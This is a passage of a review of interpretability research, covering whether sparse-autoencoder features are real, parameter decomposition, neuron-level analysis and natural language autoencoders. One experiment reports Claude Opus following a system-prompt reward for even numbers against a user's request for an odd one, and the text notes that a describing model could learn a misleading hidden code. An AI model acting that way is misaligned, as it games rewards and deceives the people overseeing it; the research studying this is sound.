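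Shih and colleagues tested only two settings, both chosen because steering worked well in them. In their experiments, copying the model's real activation at one layer had almost no effect, perhaps because the information the model needs is spread over several layers or tokens. A failed intervention at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use what the researcher changed.

### Changing the question as well

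Shih and colleagues also ran a stronger test. They trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Part of the state was a bit, 0 or 1, that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written text, and checked what the model did next.

When Shih and colleagues edited a bit in a Qwen model, the next state followed from the edited bit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. With random edits of the same kind, this happened in about 2% of cases. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's answer changed to fit the new move. A direction that only pushed the model towards one particular answer would not make the answer change with the move, so the model was computing from the edited value.

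The same approach could strengthen the case that Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step. A researcher could make the same swap from Texas to California in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city instead of its capital. If later layers use the injected features as a representation of California, Haiku should answer "Los Angeles". If it answers "Sacramento" again, the features are probably just promoting that word.

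## Does a good reconstruction show that the features belong to the network?

Researchers test only a few of a dictionary's features with experiments like the swap from Texas to California. For the rest, their evidence is usually that the dictionary rebuilds the activations well and that its features have sensible labels. If a feature is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", people tend to say that the network has a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

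Saying that a network has a feature for a bridge could mean only that its activations contain information about the bridge. It could also mean that the network represents the bridge as a single unit, in which case other dictionaries should find that unit too. A third possible meaning is that later layers use the unit to produce the output. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a similar scale. Reading a property from the activations supports a claim near the bottom, while claims near the top need interventions.

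### Other ways to get a good fit

Some features may reflect the input text rather than the network's computation. A dictionary can easily learn a feature for the word "bridge" from that token's embedding, whether or not later layers use it.

Other features may come from the sparsity penalty. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone who looks out every day at a tree beside a sidewalk and has to describe the view with a tiny vocabulary. That person would find it useful to invent the word "sidewalktree". A dictionary trained with a sparsity penalty may similarly merge two things that often occur together, even if the network represents them separately.

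A very large dictionary, such as one with 73,728 features for a vector of 2,304 numbers, also has so many directions that some feature will probably track a given concept fairly well by luck.

Researchers have tested how much these alternatives matter by removing something that should be essential, such as the network's training, and checking whether the scores drop.

### SAEs trained on random networks

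In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE. To score a label, they marked some tokens in a set of texts and asked the language model which of the marked tokens the feature was active on.

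The trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model had overlapping label scores and broadly similar variance explained. The label scores fell almost to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token in the trained network a new random code every time it appeared. The label scores therefore depended more on each token keeping the same code than on the network having learned anything.

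A simple calculation shows how a random network could produce readable features. Suppose the activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the few features of the text that are active and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are still active. An SAE could therefore find features of the text in the output of an untrained layer. Real layers are nonlinear, but in toy experiments a random MLP preserved this sparse structure and seemed to add to it.

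The SAEs did find different kinds of features in trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random networks it stayed low, so most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

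The gap in label scores was also wider for smaller models. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They claim only that the average label score cannot show whether SAEs learn anything extra from a trained network. A feature for the word "bridge" is present in a random network's activations even though the network has not learned to use it, so a good label and a low reconstruction error can't establish that a trained network uses a feature.

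### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted the SAE's training instead. In one version, the decoder vectors were fixed at random values, so the SAE could learn when to activate each feature but not what the feature writes. In another, the encoder vectors were fixed at random values, so the SAE could learn each feature's threshold and what it writes, but not the direction it responds to. In a third, the decoder vectors started at random values and could turn by at most 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions).

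The table gives results for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an average of 160 active. The probing column shows how accurately the best single feature predicts a property such as a text's language or sentiment, where guessing would give 50%. In one example of the editing test, the researchers replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer about the language spoken there as French.

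| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 57% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 64% | 0.64 |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose decoder was kept close to its random starting values got almost the same label score as a fully trained one, 0.88 compared with 0.90.

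The results of Korznikov and colleagues suggest that training an SAE helps, but by so little on some tests that a good score is weak evidence of what the SAE has learned. Their claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. The closest results come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across 30 comparisons covering different layers and models, the trained SAE always explained significantly more variance. It was also significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

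The third version is also less random than it sounds. If a decoder vector starts in direction $w$, it can move to

$$0.8\,w + 0.6\,v$$

where $v$ is any direction at right angles to $w$. It can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature it needs to represent, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to about 0.31, the SAE still explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.68 on editing. So the loose limit is not the whole explanation. They did not test transcoders, and they don't assume that the same gaps would appear there.

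They also made artificial activations with known features, which were 3,200 random directions. Each activation was a vector of 100 numbers, built by adding an average of 20 of these directions. Some features were active on about one sample in 16, others on one in 300,000. Four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of features and the correct L0, explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

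The recovered features were mostly the most common ones, so the low percentages make the failure look worse than it was. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations. But the result was worse in a second test, where every feature was equally common. One SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained the information needed to find them. TopK lost this advantage on Gemma, where its restricted versions again performed nearly as well as the trained one.

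### SAEs that differ only in their random start

If a network has a definite set of features, two SAEs trained in the same way should find many of the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors did too.

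Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others. Some of these unmatched features had good labels, including one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

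The result depends on the kind of SAE. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activations were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found that smaller SAEs of that kind, trained on GPT-2, shared more than 90% of their features. The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features that the network "truly" uses.

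Two SAEs can have low overlap even when all their features belong to the network. Suppose a network has 100,000 equally important features and each SAE has room for 32,768 of them. If each SAE picks its features at random, only about a third will be shared. But low overlap does mean that we can't treat one SAE's features as the full list, and that a feature's absence from a dictionary is only weak evidence that the network lacks it.

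Two dictionaries can also describe the same thing in different terms. In a four-dimensional space, one SAE might use four directions at right angles, and the other might use

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Both sets of directions cover the whole space, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would match none of them.

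*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 96 SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the dictionaries are smaller and only the decoder vectors had to match. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable features of different SAEs covered much the same region of the activation space, although their individual directions differed. That region has an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so some of the overlap would happen by chance.

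The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a random selection of stable features, and then four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the stable features worsened both the reconstruction and the next-token loss far more. Labels mentioned fragments of words for 39% of unstable features, compared with 11% of stable ones. A feature that keeps reappearing is therefore a better candidate for something the network relies on. Stability alone doesn't show that the network relies on it, though, because a feature could also reappear by reflecting structure in the text, which would be the same for every SAE.

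### Do the features help with anything?

Another test of a dictionary is whether its features make some practical task easier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a text from a network's activations. It compared probes that use up to 128 selected SAE features with five ordinary methods that use the activations directly, such as logistic regression, on 113 datasets. The questions ranged from whether a headline appeared on a front page to whether one sentence follows logically from another.

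Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and uses the best one on new data. When SAE probes were among the options, the practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

That result came from tests with plenty of data, where an SAE can add little because its features are calculated from the activations and can't contain any information that the activations lack. The SAE probes also gave no consistent improvement with few examples, very unequal classes or wrong labels, where having the right concepts ready-made ought to help. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

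In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite that update as evidence of SAEs' limitations.

These results are a good reason to try logistic regression before choosing an SAE for a classification task. They are weaker evidence about whether the features are real, because a simple probe could do just as well even if the network had exactly the features that the SAE finds. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a few successes in other tasks, including the use of SAE features to remove bias from a classifier. These successes don't prove that the features are real either, since a feature that merely correlates with the right property can be useful.

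### The case for real features

Peng and colleagues take the opposite view from Paulo and Belrose. They propose that a network's representations are built from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that differences between dictionaries come mostly from limits on size and sparsity. For a text $x$, the representation is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of atom $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its activation. There may be a huge number $M$ of atoms, but at most $K$ are active on any text.

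Peng and colleagues prove that if such atoms exist and texts combine them in enough different ways, no other exact dictionary can use fewer active features per text. Under the same conditions, an exact dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least twice as many at once on some texts. In the sidewalk example, the word "sidewalktree" is useful for describing a sidewalk and a tree together, but not for describing a tree on its own.

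Real dictionaries are too small to contain every atom and are never exact. For these, Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary of size $m$, trained with the right sparsity, recovers every atom that is common enough to satisfy

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, the atoms are in order from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. The sum on the right is how often all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary occur, added together. A larger dictionary makes this sum smaller, so it should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

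The theory predicts that larger SAEs should retain many of the features in smaller ones, and that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common to both sets of texts. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on vectors for 90 million texts.

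About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs, again with a similarity of at least 0.7. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, 26–59% of the directions matched. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. Typically about 1% of the PCA directions matched across collections, and at most 15% did. The SAE matches can't be due to luck, because random directions in these spaces almost never have a similarity close to 0.7.

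This is good evidence against the view that an SAE's features are arbitrary. It also fits the seed experiments better than it might seem to, because smaller SAEs had more in common there too, and the stable features were active more often. But the theory doesn't predict the 70%. For example, if the $i$-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the proof guarantees recovery of a number of atoms that grows with the square root of the dictionary's size, or on the order of 100 for a dictionary of 10,000. Peng and colleagues recovered many more in simulations and think a stronger proof is possible.

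Embedding models are also very different from the MLPs inside a language model that writes text one token at a time. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test the theory. PCA is also fairly easy to beat, since a small change in the data can rotate its directions whenever two of them have nearly equal variance. A harder test would be to train the same SAEs on a randomised embedding model. Heap and colleagues' argument implies that some features might persist there too, because they come from the text.

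The same doubt applies to features that match across models. The largest SAEs for the two embedding models had about 11,000 features whose activations closely matched, for subjects as specific as trade tariffs and mechanical bearings. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may be learning the same underlying atoms. Another possibility is that these features describe the texts and would appear in any reasonable dictionary of them.

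### One concept, many features

A larger dictionary often replaces one general feature with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues saw this when they tested their CLT on twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say during" feature should have been active on all twelve, but no feature was, and the features became less general as the CLT grew.

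To output "during", the network has to move the final residual stream towards the one direction that raises that token's probability, even if it treats these twelve contexts differently in its earlier layers. The twelve prompts therefore share at least this direction, which the dictionary divides among many features.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature leaves out cases that have features of their own. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. If researchers label it "US cities" after looking at some examples, the label will seem sensible but be wrong about the two largest cities. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled some features even in arithmetic, where they could check them against every possible sum. They had thought that one feature covered any sum ending in 5, but it covered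 only adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Critics often treat splitting as evidence that there is no right set of features, but Peng and colleagues predict that the general feature should come back if the dictionary grows enough. They found this for some prefixes. The table shows how often the feature for the prefix "a" was active on inputs with three longer prefixes:

| Features in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
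|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The smallest SAE has one feature for the whole family. The middle one can use fewer active features by merging "a" with "ab" in a single direction, and likewise for the other prefixes, so the general feature stops firing on most of them. The largest has enough features to represent "a" and the longer prefixes separately.

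The largest SAE was also allowed 128 active features per text, compared with 32 for the smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same allowance, the dip disappeared. The main cause of splitting may therefore be too few active features rather than too many features in the dictionary.

Peng and colleagues' account could apply to the "during" test. Ameisen and colleagues increased the sparsity penalty as they made their CLTs for Haiku larger, to keep the number of active features from rising. If the account does apply, a large CLT with a weaker penalty might have a general "say during" feature, but its graphs would also have more nodes to read. For now, Ameisen and colleagues recover the general concept by grouping features into supernodes by hand, which partly reflects their own judgement about which features belong together.

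## Can the gap be closed or avoided?

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by training better replacement models. They have also tried to avoid it by splitting up the original network's weights, analyzing its neurons directly, or having a language model describe its activations in words. So far, each approach has left a gap of its own.

### Training a better replacement

Widening the dictionary helps up to a point. The curves fitted to SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4 level off with roughly a fifth of the variance unexplained, and in the 18-layer research model, larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the effects of interventions. In Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features used nearly all their features, but the larger ones split existing features instead of adding new ones.

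Skip transcoders also lower the error, but on GPT-2 their attribution graphs were generally no better.

Attention is harder to replace than MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues say that researchers have struggled to find one dictionary method that works for both. One difficulty is that a single computation can be spread across several of an attention layer's units, called heads. Most replacement models therefore do not replace attention, and attribution graphs hold it fixed.

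There has been more progress on errors that compound from layer to layer. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, gave their transcoders an easier task. They compared a base model with a version that had further training to reason at length before answering. Each transcoder learns only how the further training changed one MLP:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + \text{TC}(x)$$

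They also trained the transcoders with a bridging loss, which connects the original network and the replacement partway through. Let $h_\ell$ be the original's residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $\hat{h}_\ell$ the replacement's. Write $O_{>\ell}$ for the original's remaining layers, $R_{>\ell}$ for the replacement's, and $P$ for the original's prediction. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}} = \sum_\ell D_{\text{KL}}\big(P \,\|\, O_{>\ell}(\hat{h}_\ell)\big) + \sum_\ell D_{\text{KL}}\big(P \,\|\, R_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big)$$

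The left-hand sum feeds the replacement's activations into the original's later layers. If an early transcoder makes an error that only a later transcoder can correct, the original layers won't correct it, and the loss rises. The right-hand sum feeds correct activations into the replacement's later layers, so those layers can't depend on particular errors in their input. The bridging loss therefore targets the problem that appeared when transcoders trained under one test protocol failed under another. It covers only the combinations that switch once between original and replacement layers, out of $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, possible choices of which layers to replace in a 28-layer network.

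On a pair of models with 7 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues measured how often the most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's:

| Model | Different top prediction |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, plus transcoders with an L0 of 0.1 | 13.6% |
| The same, plus transcoders with an L0 of 10 | 9.2% |
| The same, with the MLPs retrained directly instead | 8.5% |

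The last row shows roughly the best result to expect, because the training texts came from a different reasoning model. The transcoders nearly reached it with very few active features. The KL divergence fell steadily as Hu and colleagues replaced fewer layers, which suggests the later transcoders weren't compensating for earlier ones. The replacement models could write coherent answers thousands of tokens long, and the 32-billion-parameter ones closely matched the reasoning model's accuracy on benchmarks.

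Much of this success comes from leaving the base model's MLPs in place, and nobody has explained those. Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these features more than halved the length of the answers, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers. But they found that the hesitation depends largely on computation in the base model, so the features help show what the extra training changed but leave most of the mechanism unexplained.

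### Splitting up the weights

Instead of training substitutes for a network's layers, Bushnaq and colleagues divide its weights into simple pieces and work out which pieces it needs for each prediction. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains three things together:

1. **The pieces.** VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

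Piece $c$ measures its input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps $\Delta$ small. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so VPD could in principle separate computations that are in superposition.

2. **Their importance.** A second network looks at the activations and gives each piece an importance $g_c$ on each token. An importance of 0 means that removing the piece should not change the output, and 1 means that the output needs it. Penalties encourage VPD to use few important pieces per token, and to make each piece important on few tokens.

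3. **The removals.** VPD multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and does the same to the remainder, whose importance is always 0. It can therefore remove any amount of an unimportant piece but must keep all of a piece with an importance of 1. The training loss includes the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after. VPD chooses some of the numbers at random, and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. This search is the adversarial part.

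Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that always removes all the unimportant pieces together could discard both. An adversary would remove only one, which changes the output by 3, so VPD has to treat both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a more extreme example, in which someone invents a separate piece for every training text, each giving the right output for its own text, and puts the rest of the weights into one final piece. The pieces would add up to the true weights, and each text would need only one of them. But they would form a lookup table, like the features that let a cross-layer transcoder skip a step. An adversary can expose this by leaving the pieces for other texts switched on, which ruins the output.

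### What the pieces explain

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to 24 weight matrices in their 67-million-parameter language model. It used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were important on any one token. In this table, the last column shows how far through its own training the network had the same loss:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
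| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the pieces and the remainder together make up the original network, so there is no gap when all of them are included. A gap appears when only the roughly 205 pieces that a token is said to need are kept. The network then performs only as well as it did 12% of the way through training.

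The results are worse when an adversary searches for damaging removals. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a KL divergence of at most 10.8, so removing certain "unimportant" pieces is far more harmful than guessing at random.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that VPD should only have to withstand removals that a researcher might realistically make, not every such attack. Unused parts of a network can interfere slightly with its output, and an adversary can combine these small effects into a large one. The proposed standard seems reasonable for someone planning an edit, but it leaves unclear when a researcher can say that a piece played no part in an answer.

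When each method used its standard training, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. But VPD trains on the network's output, while the transcoders had trained on each layer's activations. With the same training goals, VPD no longer had a general advantage, although it was more stable when the test protocol changed.

VPD did better at avoiding feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, twice and four times as many pieces as in the main experiment, and by a stricter count it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. This suggests that the number it uses depends on the network rather than on how many it is given, though it doesn't show that these are the right pieces.

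VPD also works on attention. In one layer, a pair of pieces acts across several attention heads to make tokens attend to those just before them. Removing one of the two greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same kind mostly had little effect. An attribution graph with frozen attention could not have shown this.

A bracket-closing example shows why the method of removal matters. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 55%. Removing certain attention pieces from the original model lowers this to 1.5%, so those pieces matter. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same pieces from a graph of the computation. When they switched off everything outside the graph, the probability stayed near 100%, as though the pieces were unnecessary. When an adversary chose what else to switch on, it fell to 2.1%. The simpler test also produced a graph of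 14 pieces that predicted ">" correctly, but this graph failed completely against an adversary. For a similar prediction earlier in the same text, the adversarial method kept 162 pieces.

Even a correct graph would not fully explain the computation. An attribution graph records how strongly one part influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the rule that connects them. Suppose part A is 2 and part B is 4. B might be twice A or the square of A, and an arrow from A to B doesn't show which. If A rises to 3, B would be 6 under the first rule and 9 under the second. Bushnaq and colleagues call an account that includes such rules a computational graph, and acknowledge that they have produced only attribution graphs. Their graphs can't be used to calculate the model's output without running the model.

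Their arrows can also have the wrong strength, because they measure how the network responds to small changes. If an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change has little effect, even though removing the cause of that attention might have a large effect.

One way to test an explanation is to use it to edit the network. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that is active at the start of emoticons and changed its output. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o", but ordinary training on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers had also chosen this task because a few pieces seemed devoted to it.

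All of these results come from a very small language model. Researchers have applied SAEs and transcoders to commercial models, but it is still unknown whether VPD would work at that scale.

### Reading the neurons

Linsefors (2026), one of VPD's developers, gives four reasons in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* to expect superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One is that the 67-million-parameter model has 12,288 MLP neurons, more than the number of pieces VPD uses for the model's MLPs and attention together. This comparison is suggestive at most, because the number of pieces depends on the penalties used to train VPD. But if Linsefors is right, researchers could study neurons without first splitting anything up.

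In October, Cammarata (2026) made a much stronger version of this case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, the interpretability company that led the work on VPD, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. For example, one famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

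Cammarata suggests that neurons often come to detect related things as they develop. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because the two can have different roles. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

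A companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tests how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts used to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%, but on the scaling curve used earlier, that is equivalent to cutting the training compute by about 44%.

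Tigges and colleagues then used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because the description "Colorado" would usually be enough to tell the two apart even if the neuron responded only to something more specific about Colorado.

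They also ran a harder test, using the descriptions to simulate each neuron's activations token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. This is close to the test that researchers had considered too expensive for large SAEs in 2023, and it measures what a human reader would know about the neuron from its description. But the result covers only strong activations, and the remaining 27% is a gap between the neuron and its description.

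Neurons have no reconstruction error because they belong to the original network. But a graph that keeps only the strongest neurons and labels them leaves out the weak activations and whatever the labels miss. It may also need a learned correction. On Gemma 3 4B, pruned neurons gave very poor predictions until Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a matrix for each layer to correct the neurons' output.

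### How many neurons are too many?

The pruning result comes from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer also has a shared expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that, counting the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

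inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In families of ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
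| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

No one could read a diagram with 286,000 neurons for every token. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model averaged 88 active features, though it damaged the predictions much more. Particular behaviours could still have small explanations in terms of neurons, because the neuron counts are for keeping the loss low on all text, which requires everything the network might use. Earlier work found that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

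Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of how these models sort tokens among experts. An expert that receives mostly tokens from computer code will have neurons that seem to specialise in code. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the model's own sorting, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not test Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

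testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a broader objection, that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. The proposed tests include gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to bypass its safety training. These are good choices, because a dictionary has already failed on this kind of text. When Haiku received a malicious request with scrambled letters, error nodes took over the attribution graph. A neuron can't disappear into an error node, but its description could still be wrong about unfamiliar text.

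The news summary also reports objections from outside Goodfire. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That number can only be a guess, since there is no agreed way to measure understanding, but labelling neurons is far from explaining how they work together. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

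### Describing activations in words

A feature label is usually a short phrase that someone writes after the dictionary has finished training. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use text as the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each one from two copies of the language model they want to study:

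1. The **verbaliser** receives an activation from one layer, inserted into its prompt in place of a token, and writes a few paragraphs describing it.
2. The **reconstructor** reads only that text and tries to produce the original activation.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises

$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions and receives a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions.

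This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Training could produce a code in which "piano" means that the input is in French. The reconstruction might then be excellent, but the text would mislead a human reader. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on ordinary summaries of the text leading up to the activation, then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point.

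That first stage alone explains about 30–40% of the variance, and the full training raises this to 60–80%. A description that summarises the input without explaining what the network does with it can therefore achieve a large part of the final score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code in the descriptions. Reordering the points in them, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which would be unlikely if the information depended on exact wording. The descriptions also became more informative over training, and accuracy on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

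But the descriptions contained many false claims about the input, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text didn't mention. A mistake like this can still help the reconstructor, because a wrong source from the right country and period may lead to nearly the right activation.

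Researchers tested whether reconstruction error could identify false claims by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to make this a reliable check. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were true more often than those that did not. Researchers found these patterns in claims they could check against the input. The patterns may not hold as well for claims about what the model is thinking, where there is usually nothing to check against.

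Interventions give some independent support. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyme, the description of one activation mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the change may simply have promoted that word.

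Another experiment avoids that problem. The user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, odd answers became much more common. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems to have affected how the model represented the reward.

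In the most convincing case, the researchers could check the descriptions against the training data. An early version of Opus sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions suggested that it had classed the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples with a translated prompt and an untranslated answer, and they found some.

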